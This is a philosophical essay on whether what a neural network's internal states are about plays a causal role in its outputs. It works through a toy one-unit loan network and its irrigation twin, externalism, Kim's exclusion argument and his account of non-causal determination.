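# Must content-level explanations of neural network behaviour be causally efficacious?

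## The question, and a small network to test it on

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. Banks use these networks to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on them. People who explain what a network did often cite what its internal states are about. They might say that it refused a loan because it took the applicant to be a credit risk. Yet the numbers inside the network already determine its output, whatever anyone takes them to be about. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar puzzle about beliefs and brains. Some of them, along with researchers who study the insides of networks, now disagree about whether such an explanation is any good if the states' being about something plays no part in causing the output.

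An example from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a book on the philosophical foundations of AI, shows why the question might matter. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. A program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what the 550 means, what makes it mean that, and which considerations about her led to it. The bank can describe how the program computes and how its developers trained it, and it could print out every multiplication that went into her score. From the printout Lucie would know why the number came out as 550 and not 720, but not why that number is a verdict on her credit, or what about her counted against her. Alfred, a sceptic in the book, thinks there is nothing more to know, since the outputs of such programs are only "causal prods" to the people who read them. Cappelen and Dever disagree, and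 they also criticise the attempt to explain networks by their inner mechanisms alone.

SmartCredit is imaginary, but it is a familiar type of network, made of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number (a *weight*), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network may have billions of weights, and may work very well even though its developers can't say how.

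A network with one inner unit is enough for most of the argument. The following one is an invention for the purpose, comes from no published work, and is far cruder than anything a bank would use. It has two inputs, m and s. It computes

h = max(0, m − s)

and outputs 1 if h ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise. The weights are thus +1 on m and −1 on s, and the function max(0, ·) replaces any negative sum with zero, as units in real networks commonly do. In the loan network m is the number of payments that an applicant has missed, s is the applicant's years of steady income, and an output of 1 means "refuse". Five missed payments and one year of income give h = 4 and an output of 1. With the same five missed payments and four years of income, h would be 1, the output would be 0, and the applicant would get the loan.

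### What a state is, and what it is about

One explanation of why the network refused the applicant with m = 5 and s = 1 is that 5 minus 1 is 4, which is above the threshold. Another is that the network registered a high credit risk. The first is a *mechanistic explanation* because it cites the parts of the network, what they compute and how they are connected. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that such explanations are common across the sciences and that a good one shows how to change the result as well as how it came about. The second is a *content-level explanation* because it cites what an internal state represents. It would also be *intentional* if it cited beliefs, desires or goals, though few people would say that a network that does one subtraction has beliefs.

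The two answers depend on a distinction between vehicle and content. The *content* of a state is what the state is about or means. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) uses the word the same way. The *vehicle* is whatever carries the content: ink on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain, the activation 4 in the loan network. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside networks, often blur the two. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, connected by weights to other features, and sometimes something in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. This matters because an experimenter who has shown that a "feature" causes an output may have shown only that the vehicle causes it.

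For Williams and colleagues, the causal interactions are between vehicles, which act on one another and produce the output. Content, they write, "makes sense of the cascade of causal interactions between vehicles". This does not resolve the difficulty, because it is unclear what making sense of the cascade means if content has no part in it.

Defining representation in causal terms does not settle whether content is causally efficacious. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the term "representation", describes a conception on which an internal state represents something only if it has a demonstrable causal role in behaviour. The unit h meets this condition, because forcing it from 4 to 1 removes the refusal. This shows only that the vehicle is a cause. On this conception, being a cause is necessary for having content at all, but it remains open whether the content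 itself contributes to any effect.

One recent experiment suggests that vehicles and contents can also be separated in practice. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the transfer of an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, the pattern reliably pushed Phi-3's output towards the region associated with the original input. But the text that Phi-3 then wrote freely diverged in content from the source, and the experimenters claim only to have transferred a vehicle. Free text is an indirect measure of what an inner state is about, so the result illustrates the distinction more than it proves anything about content.

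### The same weights in a field

Now suppose a farmer has a network with the same weights and threshold. Here m is the number of days without rain, s is the number of days the stored water will last, and an output of 1 means "open the valve".

| | Loan network | Irrigation network |
|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | five missed payments | five days without rain |
| s = 1 | one year of steady income | one day's supply of water |
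| h = 4 | high credit risk | high need for water |
| output 1 | refuse | open the valve |

Suppose too that each network was trained for its own task, one on records of borrowers and the other on records of crops, and that both happened to end up with the same weights. No one could tell the networks apart by inspecting their numbers. If h is about credit in one and water in the other, the difference must come from outside the arithmetic, from what feeds the inputs, what people do with the outputs, or the history of training.

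This is a small case of *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on a system's history or surroundings and not only on its internal state. The standard illustration is a thinker on a distant planet who is physically identical to someone on Earth. In the version given by PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation*, the Earthling thinks about water because there is water around, while the twin, who grew up with a different substance that seems like water, thinks about that substance. Cappelen and Dever defend a moderate externalism about AI, on which internal states may help fix content, and the environment and society also help fix it. Their book includes an earlier case like the twin networks, in which a perverse programmer relabels a skin-checking program and a stop-sign detector without changing either one's code. The loan and irrigation networks differ in more than their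 labels, since they also have different consequences and, loosely speaking, different sensors.

A reader of the weights runs into the same limit. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of networks that had learned to play Atari games, along with a description of the inputs and the available actions, and asked which game each had learned. Claude met the study's criterion on three of the four networks. It could tell from the weights which bytes of the console's memory had an outsized influence, but it had to draw on what it already knew about the games to say what those bytes stood for. This is what an externalist would expect, though the experiment covered only four networks and concerns how one finds out about content, not what determines it.

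Somebody may object that h is too simple to have content in either network, or that it has the same thin content in both, something like "the first quantity exceeds the second by 4". Even if the first objection is right, it does little harm, because a very large network could also have a twin. The network here is small so that its complete mechanism fits on one line. The second objection is more serious. It would remove the difference between the twins, but only by leaving out credit and water, which the people who gave the explanations were talking about.

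### Efficacious and relevant

A property is *causally efficacious* when a cause produces its effect in virtue of having that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. The outline of the dent is due to the paperweight's shape and the depth is due to its mass, while its colour affects neither. The same entry borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The note may belong to a meaningful word, but the glass would break even if the word were nonsense. Content would be efficacious if it were more like the paperweight's mass than like the meaning of the soprano's word. PhilPapers gives an everyday case where it seems to be. You put a bucket over the fire partly because you believe that the water in it is frozen, and your belief appears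 to have this effect in virtue of being a belief that the water is frozen rather than, say, that it is steaming hot.

*Causally relevant* is the weaker term. It applies to any property that belongs in a causal explanation of the effect, whether or not the property is itself efficacious. Usage varies. The Stanford entry treats the two expressions as equivalent, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for their properties. The distinction is useful because some philosophers hold that content is causally relevant but not efficacious. There is also no settled theory of causal relevance, and Loewer (1998), in *Mental causation*, saw no consensus on what it is for properties of any kind, mental or not.

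The twins raise a problem for content because they differ only in relational properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good counterfeit dollar in a soda machine. The machine delivers the can because of the note's size, design and texture, and where the note was printed makes no difference. The content of h looks rather like the note's origin. It is a real fact about the state, but the threshold does not respond to it.

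### Three things to explain

The paperweight has another lesson in it. Shape accounts for the outline of the dent and mass for the depth, so nobody can say which property was efficacious without saying which feature of the effect is in question. Philosophers call the fact that an explanation sets out to explain its *explanandum*, and the loan network offers at least three:

1. The output is 1.
2. The output is a refusal.
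3. The network is usually right.

The inputs, the weights and the threshold determine that the output is 1. The irrigation network gives the same output for the same reason, and so would a third copy that ran on random numbers and was connected to nothing. Learning that h is about credit does not help someone who already knows the arithmetic to predict this output, so it is hard to see what, if anything, content contributes here.

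The output counts as a refusal only in the bank. The arithmetic alone cannot explain this, since the farmer's network does the same arithmetic and refuses nobody. Part of the explanation is plainly the bank's practice of closing an application when a 1 appears. This practice seems to make the 1 a refusal in the way that the rules of chess make a position checkmate, which is not obviously causation. But one may also want to know why this applicant got a refusal and not an offer. "Because of her credit risk" is the right kind of answer to that question, since both it and the fact to be explained concern loans, but whether it is a causal answer is open to dispute.

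The network is usually right, which is a fact about many applicants and what became of them. Suppose nine in ten of the people it refuses would have defaulted, while only half the fields that the farmer's network waters, on unusual soil, need water. The two networks have the same weights but different success rates. To explain the bank's success, we have to mention that missed payments and unsteady income correlate with default, and thus that h correlates with what it is supposedly about. Content now looks much harder to leave out of the explanation. A sceptic can reply that the correlation explains the success and that calling it "content" adds nothing; *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes a wide belief that a correlation or causal link alone does not amount to content. But the training procedure kept these weights because they led to good predictions about borrowers, so the correlation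 between h and default may have helped cause the weights, even if it plays no part in the subtraction the network now performs.

A conclusion about content may therefore hold for one of these facts but not another. Two people who seem to disagree about "the network's behaviour" may have different facts in mind.

### Three positions

Many philosophers hold that content must be efficacious if it is to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide belief, going back to Donald Davidson's work of 1963, that what goes on in a person's mind could not explain their behaviour if it had no causal connection to it. The same reasoning applies to networks. A story about credit risk that fits a refusal but had no part in causing it looks like a rationalisation. Some people who accept this are sure that content explains and infer that it must be efficacious somehow, while others are sure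 that it is inert and give up the explanations. A middle position is to appeal to "narrow" content, which does not depend on the surroundings. According to a survey note on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, arguments for narrow content often start from the idea that the externalist's kind is incompatible with efficacy.

Others hold that content can explain without being efficacious. In the theory of action, a minority of "noncausalists", including Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon, deny that psychological explanation needs mental causation. The PhilArchive note ascribes to Pierre Jacob the less radical view that externalist content is compatible with causal relevance, if not with efficacy. Anyone who takes either view needs an account of what makes a content-level explanation right or wrong. The account must explain why it is a mistake to say that h registers the applicant's star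 sign. It can't do so on the grounds that star signs aren't efficacious, because on these views credit risk isn't efficacious either.

Finally, content may turn out to be efficacious once causation is properly understood. On the interventionist view of causal explanation, we explain something by finding what makes a difference to it, which lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts this view and applies it to networks. One of its examples is a small network whose inner units come in pairs. The activations in the first pair are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. A simpler model, with a single variable for "these two inputs match", correctly predicts how the output changes when someone alters the pair's activations. An interventionist can therefore treat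 that variable as a cause in its own right, and not as a loose way of talking about the units.

Geiger and colleagues also connect content with causal role, since they hold that a vehicle gets its content from its causes and effects. This is the position's best defence, but the twins show where it is vulnerable. Unlike "this applicant is a credit risk", "these two inputs match" describes a relation among numbers inside the system. Lowering h from 4 to 1 in the bank's network turns a refusal into an offer, and an interventionist may want to count that as a difference that the registered risk made, but the same change in the farmer's network shuts a valve.

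## Conceptual arguments that content does no causal work

Nobody disputes that the activation of h helps cause the output, but it is disputed whether it does so because of its content. Philosophers have two main arguments that it does not. The first starts from the twins, which differ in content but not in anything the arithmetic uses. The second, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed, does not depend on the twins. It starts from the claim that the output already has a complete physical cause, which leaves no causal role for content. Both arguments were originally about minds and brains, but in some ways they apply better to networks.

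### The argument from externalism

Take the applicant with m = 5 and s = 1, and the field with the same two numbers.

1. In the bank h is about credit risk, and in the field it is about the need for water.
2. The two networks have the same weights and, on these inputs, the same activations.
3. The number that a network outputs depends only on its inputs, weights and activations.
4. So both networks output 1, and exchanging one content for the other would leave the output at 1.
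5. If exchanging a property in this way leaves the effect as it was, the cause does not produce the effect in virtue of that property.
6. So h does not produce the 1 in virtue of being about credit risk.

Step 5 needs further support, because exchanging one cause for another can leave the effect unchanged. Aspirin and ibuprofen both relieve headaches, so swapping them may make no difference, even though each causes relief. Credit and water might likewise be two contents that happen to have the same effect. The third copy of the network, which runs on random numbers and is connected to nothing, makes this hard to believe. Its h is about neither credit nor water, and probably about nothing at all, but it also outputs 1 when the random numbers happen to be 5 and 1. All three copies share the activation, which is the obvious candidate for the cause.

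Stephen Stich turned a similar thought into a rule for psychology in 1978. His principle of autonomy allows psychologists to explain behaviour only by properties that supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical state. Stich argued that a perfect replica of a person would act as the person does even though it lacked the person's past, so the past is irrelevant to psychological explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who concluded that content has no role in an explanatory psychology. Applied to the networks, the principle rules out explanations that mention credit. But the six steps above concern only causation, so they support this restriction on explanation only if we add the premise that what does not cause cannot explain. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske accepted a premise of this kind, holding that explanatory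 relevance must be causal relevance. Anyone who doubts the premise can accept all six steps and still explain refusals by credit risk.

Ned Block's *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990) presents a paradox for anyone who thinks of the mind as a kind of computer. The content of a thought seems relevant to what the thinker does, and this content is supposed to be the meaning of some internal representation. But the processors that handle the representation respond only to its form. In the loan network, the form is the number 4. Brian Cantwell Smith made much the same point about hardware at a workshop that Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) describe in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*. A binary adder is easiest to understand as adding zeros and ones, but what we take its states to stand for has no effect on the circuit.

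### Covariation, narrow content and relational powers

Dretske's soprano example makes the case for the efficacy of content look weaker than it is. She could sing almost any word on the high note, so the word's meaning and its pitch vary independently. In the bank example, however, h rises with the risk it registers. If h had registered a low risk, the applicant would have got the loan, and some philosophers think efficacy requires only that counterfactuals like this be true. They concede that an internal property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "causal surrogate", produces the effect on each occasion. But they hold that this property correlates with the content so reliably that the effect depends on the content too.

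The worry is that content makes no difference to the output. If we hold the activation at 4 and take away the content, by moving the network to the field, the output is still 1. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied to this objection in the case of brain states by arguing that it would count equally against the brain state. If someone's decision to turn on the light stayed the same but the brain state underlying it changed, the person would still flip the switch. This does not hold for networks in general. Suppose that an engineer replaces h with a unit from another bank's network, where a high activation stands for a safe applicant, so that the new unit computes max(0, s − m). For the applicant with 5 and 1, its activation is 0. This registers a bad risk, just as h did, but 0 is below the threshold, so she gets the loan. The output has changed with the activation, even though the content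 is the same. One might object that 0 no longer means "bad risk" in a network that responds to it by granting the loan. In that case content depends partly on what the threshold does with the activation, and it is hard to see how it could also explain what the threshold does.

Another reply appeals to narrow content, which leaves out history and surroundings. The twins are exact internal duplicates, so they must share the same narrow content, and the argument from externalism would not apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this reply to a defence of the claim that the value of money is efficacious in a vending machine. Someone could say that a genuine coin and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value". It would always be present when the machine responded, but it wouldn't be anything we ordinarily call value.

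For h, the candidate is the thin content "the first quantity exceeds the second by 4". This is as good a cause of the output as the activation is, but only because the two are hard to tell apart. A defender might instead define narrow content by its role, as the content of any state that arises when m is well above s and leads to an output of 1. It is then true but empty to say that such a state leads to an output of 1, just as it is to say that whatever causes sleep causes sleep. An empty description can still pick out a real cause. Donald Davidson's example was "the cause of the fire caused the fire", which is true and becomes informative once we learn that the cause was a match. In the loan network, however, the more informative description is h = 4, which describes the activation. Both kinds of narrow content also leave out credit.

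The remaining replies keep externalist content and dispute step 3 or what follows from it. *It Is What You Think* rejects the assumption that a thing's causal powers depend only on what is inside it, and traces that assumption to the idea that nothing acts at a distance. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor gives a simple example of a relational property that does bring causal powers with it. A lump of rock is a planet only because of how it is related to a star, and whether it is a planet affects its path and so what it can collide with. Being about credit is also a relational property, and we can't rule it out as a cause just because it is relational.

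Fodor himself did not think that the contents of twins pass the test. He argued that to find out whether two things have the same causal powers, we must compare what each would do in the other's context. The farmer's network would refuse exactly the same people at the bank as the bank's own network, and the bank's network would open the valve in the field on the same days as the farmer's. The planet is different, because moving the rock away from its star changes how the rock moves.

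Millhouse and colleagues report a biological version of the twins from the philosopher Lisa Miracchi. Similar bits of neural circuitry detect flies in one species of frog and ants in another, and one can imagine transplanting them without changing how the frogs behave. Miracchi herself defends "semantic efficacy", the view that content makes a causal difference to what agents do. She thinks the transplant story is misleading about animals, because a real frog keeps track of flies with many mechanisms rather than a single signal. These mechanisms compensate for one another and respond constantly to feedback from the surroundings, so the flies themselves take part in the process that the frog's states are about.

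This reply is weak for the loan network, which computes one number in one pass, but stronger for the irrigation network. Opening the valve drains the tank, which lowers s, which raises h, which makes the valve more likely to open the next day. Nobody could find this fault from the weights, because it depends on how tanks and water behave. We therefore cannot describe what the system does over a season without mentioning water. On any single day, however, the network still computes its output from that day's m and s, and s falls because the tank loses water, not because h is *about* water.

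Another response is that the causally relevant properties are the ones that figure in our best causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober, who wrote a 1991 paper on the efficacy of content, among others. On this view, if the best explanation of a refusal cites credit risk, then credit risk is causally relevant, and a philosopher who says otherwise has misunderstood causation. Two familiar complaints are that the view may show that content is relevant without explaining how it could be, and that it seems to base claims about what causes what on how people explain things. The view is harder to defend for networks. Explaining people by their beliefs has some authority because it is an old and successful practice, but explaining networks by what their units represent is recent, and its worth is exactly what is in dispute.

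### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if h had no twin, its content would not be the only candidate cause of the output. The exclusion argument has five premises.

1. *Supervenience.* There can be no difference in what h registers without a physical difference somewhere.
2. *Distinctness.* Registering a high credit risk is not the same property as having an activation of 4.
3. *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
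4. *Exclusion.* An effect with a sufficient cause has no further, distinct cause, unless it is overdetermined.
5. *No systematic overdetermination.* The output does not have two independent sufficient causes every time the network runs.

The network's output is a physical event, so by the causal closure of the physical it has a sufficient physical cause. Content is distinct from that cause, and the output is not overdetermined, so content does not cause the output.

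By Kim's reasoning, if content can't cause the 1, it can't cause the refusal either. Kim held, as Block (2003) sets out in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, that one mental state can bring about another only by bringing about the physical state on which the other depends. Similarly, the content of h could bring about a refusal only by bringing about the 1 that the bank treats as a refusal, and the 1 already has its cause.

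The wording of premises 3 and 4 matters. Some philosophers use "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have *only* physical causes. That claim would make the argument very short because it assumes most of the conclusion, and most philosophers do not endorse it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*. Premise 4 must exclude partial causes as well as complete ones. If it ruled out only a second *sufficient* cause, content could still be a cause that is not sufficient on its own. Kim also held that one event cannot have two complete and independent explanations, but the argument here does not depend on that principle.

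We infer closure for brains from indirect evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the conservation laws of physics and neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to neural processes. However, Lynne Rudder Baker has argued that we should give up closure if it conflicts with our practice of explaining things by mental causes, and others look for gaps in physics or chemistry that minds might fill.

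It is hard to imagine anyone looking for such a gap in a network, because its developers can write down the whole function it computes. For the loan network this takes one line, and for a large model a computer works through the function every time somebody uses the model. Anyone with the weights and the input can repeat the calculation. If the result differed, they would suspect a bug, a rounding difference or a faulty chip rather than an extra influence from meaning. Chatbots often generate their words partly at random, but the random draw is just another input. Closure also has a probabilistic version for cases where physical causes fix only the chances of an outcome.

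The weights and the input determine only a number, though, not what the bank will do with it or whether the applicant would have repaid. The number follows from them by arithmetic, as 4 follows from 5 minus 1, so strictly speaking they do not even cause it. The causal process takes place in a chip, where patterns of voltage stand in for weights and activations.

Supervenience is less straightforward than closure for a network because of the twins. In Kim's wording, quoted in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, a thing has a mental property in virtue of having, at the same time, a physical base property that necessitates it. An activation of 4 cannot be the base for being about credit, since the farmer's h has the same activation and is not about credit. The base must also include the training records, the borrowers and the bank. Most of this wider base does nothing when the network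 runs.

Many philosophers answer Kim by saying that a mental property inherits the causal powers of its physical base, as a person who steps on your toe causes pain through the foot that does the stepping. That is plausible if the base is itself a cause. *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination* defends a related conditional, that if mental properties are efficacious then so are the physical properties on which they supervene. By this conditional, h's being about credit could be efficacious in the subtraction of 1 from 5 only if the bank's lending records were too. They plainly aren't, so it seems that being about credit isn't either. A defender could say that a wide base is efficacious as long as some part of it is, but then almost anything could be made efficacious by adding an activation to it.

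The ban on overdetermination is plausible for independent causes, but content and activation are not independent. A house fire is overdetermined if somebody drops a match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action had two independent causes like these, and Kim thought the idea absurd. Training, however, has tied high values of h to bad risks, so it is no coincidence that both are present when the network refuses somebody.

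Kim also objected to overdetermination by imagining a world like ours except that the physical cause is missing. If the mental cause is sufficient by itself, he argued, it would produce the physical effect there without any physical cause, and closure would fail. Block replies that if the actual physical cause were missing, a different one would probably be in its place. Had Cain and Abel eaten different food for ten years, their bodies would have been made of other molecules, and Cain could still have strangled Abel. The loan network supports his reply. If the activation of 4 were missing but h still registered a high risk, the activation would most likely be a 3 or a 5, and either would produce a 1 by ordinary arithmetic. Block also rejects the idea that causes compete to do a fixed amount of work. If there are causal laws at several levels, each may specify a sufficient cause, and it makes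 no sense to add up their contributions.

These are good objections to Kim, but they help content less than one might hope. When h changes from 4 to 5, it is still at least 2. Being at least 2 is a more general property than being 4 and, as interventionists would stress, arguably a better candidate for the cause, but the twins share that property too.

*Content and causation* gives anyone who accepts closure three options: the psychological has no effect on the physical, it is identical with the physical, or thoughts and actions always have two sufficient causes. The content of h cannot be identical with the activation, because the twins have the same activation and different contents. So either the content has no effect on the output, or the content and the activation are each sufficient causes of it. Anyone who accepts the second option has to explain what the output would lack if the content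 were gone.

### Does exclusion leave only physics?

If the exclusion argument works against content, it may also work against many other supposed causes, because its premises are not specific to minds. A researcher who explains an output by a circuit cites something that depends on individual activations, which depend on voltages, which depend on the behaviour of electrons. At each level, something lower down is already a sufficient cause of the output. Circuits, features and neurons would then be as causally inert as content, and Kim's argument would give no reason to prefer a mechanistic explanation to a content-level one.

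Physicists do not know whether there is a bottom level of particles. Block argues that if there isn't, the exclusion principle implies that causal powers drain away for ever and nothing causes anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that his clients need not pay damages, since whether cancer ever causes death is an open question in physics. We would reject this argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle with it.

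Kim replies that the objection confuses *levels* with *orders*. Levels rank things by scale, from a person to the person's cells to the molecules in those cells. Orders rank the properties of a single thing by which of them depends on which. Socrates' goodness, for example, supervenes on his honesty, courage and wisdom, but Socrates has all four properties. Exclusion operates between orders within a single level, so if Socrates' goodness loses its causal power to his honesty, the power still belongs to Socrates and has not passed to his cells.

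Kim also had to stop causal powers from draining from one property of Socrates to the next, and for this he relied on *micro-based* properties. A thing has a micro-based property when it consists of certain parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations to one another. Being water is an example, if being water just is consisting of suitably arranged H2O. There is then only one property, so no second property competes with it to be the cause, and the whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has.

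The circuit in the loan network seems to qualify. Having this circuit just is having those inputs, weights, unit and threshold, connected as they are. The circuit gives the network the power to output 1 whenever m exceeds s by at least 2, and no single weight gives it that power.

The content of h does not qualify, because the same unit has the activation and is about credit. The two properties therefore differ only in order, and Kim thinks exclusion applies to such properties. Being about credit also cannot be an arrangement of parts inside the network, since the farmer's network has the same parts in the same arrangement.

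Kim's way of rescuing some mental properties was to treat a mental term as a label for whatever physical property plays the right role in a given kind of creature. "High credit risk" would be a label for an activation of 2 or more in the bank's network. That property would be efficacious, but "high need for water" would be a label for the same property in the other network, so the difference between credit and water would be lost. We could instead look for a micro-based property of a larger system made up of the network, the bank, its records and its borrowers. This system can do things the network can't, such as turn people down for mortgages. But h is only a small part of the system, and the content we were asking about belonged to h.

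So far, Kim's distinction appears to preserve the causal powers of circuits but not those of contents. Block's objections make the claim about circuits less secure. He points out that whether we call the ranking one of levels or of orders hardly matters, because causal power drains from property to property either way, and Kim admits that this problem remains. Micro-based properties are supposed to solve it, but they do so only if each is identical with one arrangement of parts. Many properties with a good claim to be causes can be realized by several arrangements. For example, a diamond and a piece of glass have quite different structures, but both obey the same laws of motion because both are rigid.

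The same is true of circuits. Suppose we replace h with two units that each compute max(0, (m − s)/2), and set the output to 1 when their sum is at least 2. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. An engineer would say that it compares m with s by the same circuit, built differently. If that is right, having the circuit cannot be identical with either construction, and its causal power starts to drain again. Kim usually responds to such cases by dividing the property, and here that would mean there were two circuits all along. This would be inconvenient for researchers who want to say that they have found one circuit in two separately trained models. Block also argues that nobody has justified dividing properties in this way.

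Kim's answer can therefore protect the causal role of the circuit in a particular network, provided that we are strict about what counts as the same circuit. Externalism, more than exclusion, separates this circuit from the content of h, because only the circuit lies wholly inside the network. Someone who sides with Block and gives up the exclusion principle can accept circuits, features and perhaps even narrow contents as causes, whatever they are made of. The argument from the twins would still apply to h's being about credit.

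### The number, the refusal and the success rate

The argument from externalism is convincing when what needs explaining is why the output is 1. If whatever makes h about credit lies outside the network, it is not something in virtue of which h produces that number. This argument does not rely on Kim's, so doubts about his exclusion principle don't weaken it. An externalist can accept the result without much regret, since the arithmetic explains the 1.

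The twins' effects do differ, however, when the output is described as a *refusal*, and some philosophers think content may help explain this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strategy in which a belief's physical properties explain how an arm moves, while its content explains why the movement was an attempt to get water. Similarly, the activation might explain why the output is 1, and the fact that the activation is about credit might explain why that output is a decision about credit.

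The exchange of networks counts against this as an account of efficacy. When the farmer's network replaces the bank's, its output of 1 is a refusal from the first day. If the content of h comes from its training, h is still about water, yet it still produces refusals. If the content comes from use, h is now about credit, but the bank's practice both gives h that content and makes the 1 a refusal. Content and refusal would then go together because they have a common source. However, neither the twins argument nor the closure argument excludes content from the *explanation* of the refusal. That would require Dretske's premise that explanatory relevance must be causal relevance, or something like it, and neither argument gives us a reason to believe that premise.

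The arguments bear least on why the network is usually right. The twins compute the same function but differ in how often they are right. Steps 2 and 3 guarantee that the two networks produce the same numbers, but not how often those numbers match what later happens to borrowers or crops. Closure implies that each output and each default has a sufficient cause, but it does not follow that either cause explains why the two so often go together. To explain that, we have to look at how h is related to the borrowers, and at the training that kept these weights because of that relation.

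## Kim's account of non-causal determination, and its critics

Years before he developed the exclusion argument, Kim argued that one event can settle whether another occurs without causing it. *Noncausal connections* (1993), first published in 1974, opens with an example of causal dependence, a match that would not have lit if nobody had struck it. Kim thought that some events depend on others non-causally, and that philosophers had paid attention almost exclusively to the causal cases.

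If he is right, the arguments against content may prove less than they seem to. Even if they show that the content of h does not cause the output, content may still help determine the output, or some fact about it, in another way.

### Socrates and Xanthippe

Socrates died in an Athenian prison, and at that moment his wife Xanthippe, at home, became a widow. Kim counts these as two events. On his theory, an event is a thing's having a property at a time, and events are the same only if they involve the same thing, property and time. The death and the widowing happen at the same time but involve different people and different properties.

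Kim's theory counts more events than Davidson's does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Brutus killing Caesar by stabbing him. For Kim there were two events, because stabbing and killing are different properties. Davidson would say that there was one event with two descriptions. He at first told events apart by their causes and effects, and later by their place and time. The advantage of Kim's theory, according to the encyclopedia article *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*, is that it shows which feature of a cause is lawfully connected to which feature of its effect. In the loan network, h's having an activation of 4 and h's registering a high credit risk are separate events for Kim, even though they happen to one unit at one time, so we can ask what depends on each.

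Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates' death, but Kim denies that the death caused it. She became a widow at the instant he died, though she was some distance away, and no mechanism linked the two events. The connection also seems too strong to be causal. Given that they were married, his death made her a widow by definition, whereas it takes an empirical law to connect striking a match with a flame. Kim concludes that her becoming a widow had no cause but was still determined, so he thinks universal determinism could be true even if not every event has a cause.

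It sounds odd to say that nothing caused Xanthippe to become a widow, since one might well say that the jurors who condemned Socrates did. Kim can allow for this because the jurors helped to cause his death and his death determined her widowhood, so only the last step from the jurors to her widowhood is non-causal.

Kim finds the same pattern in actions that people do *by* doing something else. When someone opens a window by turning a knob, her turning the knob causes the window to move. It does not cause her *opening* the window, which isn't a further thing that the turning sets off, yet she would not have opened the window if she had not turned the knob. Similarly, a bank that uses the loan network refuses an applicant by letting the system output a 1. The 1 may cause a letter to be sent, but it does not cause the bank to refuse, because under the bank's rules outputting the 1 is how it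 refuses.

### Explanations that track dependence

In *Explanatory Realism, Causal Realism, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1988), Kim argued that a correct explanation of one event by another depends on an objective relation between the events themselves. It isn't enough that a statement about the first makes the second less surprising, or fits well with our other beliefs. He called this view explanatory realism. By the time of *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* (1994), he held that explanations track dependence relations, of which causation is one.

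Many philosophers now hold some version of this view. *The myth of the myth of supervenience* calls them "backing theorists" because they think an underlying relation has to back every explanation. Philosophers usually contrast non-causal explanations with causal ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation*, a puddle disappears because the air around it is warm. The air and the water interact over time, and the explanation works by telling us about that interaction. There is no such interaction when we explain a fact about a whole by facts about its parts, an example that Wieland and Weber (2010) credit to Kim. They also give a stranger candidate for non-causal determination. If we are all thinking of a flagpole's shadow, then the flagpole has the property of being such that we are all thinking of its shadow. It has this property because of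 us, though we have done nothing to the flagpole.

Kim's view contradicts Dretske's premise that explanatory relevance must be causal relevance. But anyone who defends an explanatory role for content still has to show that the fact to be explained depends on the content. Showing that the content and the output are correlated is not enough, just as it would not be enough for a causal explanation.

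### Is the widowhood an event?

Some of Kim's critics deny that Xanthippe's becoming a widow is an event. First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events* describes Paul Helm's 1975 reply. Helm started from Peter Geach's distinction between real changes, which occur in the thing itself, and "merely Cambridge" changes, in which only its relations to other things alter. Xanthippe's is a merely Cambridge change. Helm argued that such changes are not events, and so can't depend on other events, causally or otherwise. David Weberman has defended the view that her becoming a widow is a real event.

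David Lewis gave a more detailed argument in *Events*. For Lewis, an event is a property of a region of space and time, and a genuine event must be mostly *intrinsic*, consisting mainly in what goes on inside the region. Xanthippe's becoming a widow in her house fails this test, because it depends almost entirely on what happens to Socrates in a prison elsewhere. Lewis also thought that a list of events that included both the death and the widowhood would count the death twice, and he objected that the two would depend on each other without either causing the other. However, he rested his case on what counting the widowhood as an event would imply about other events.

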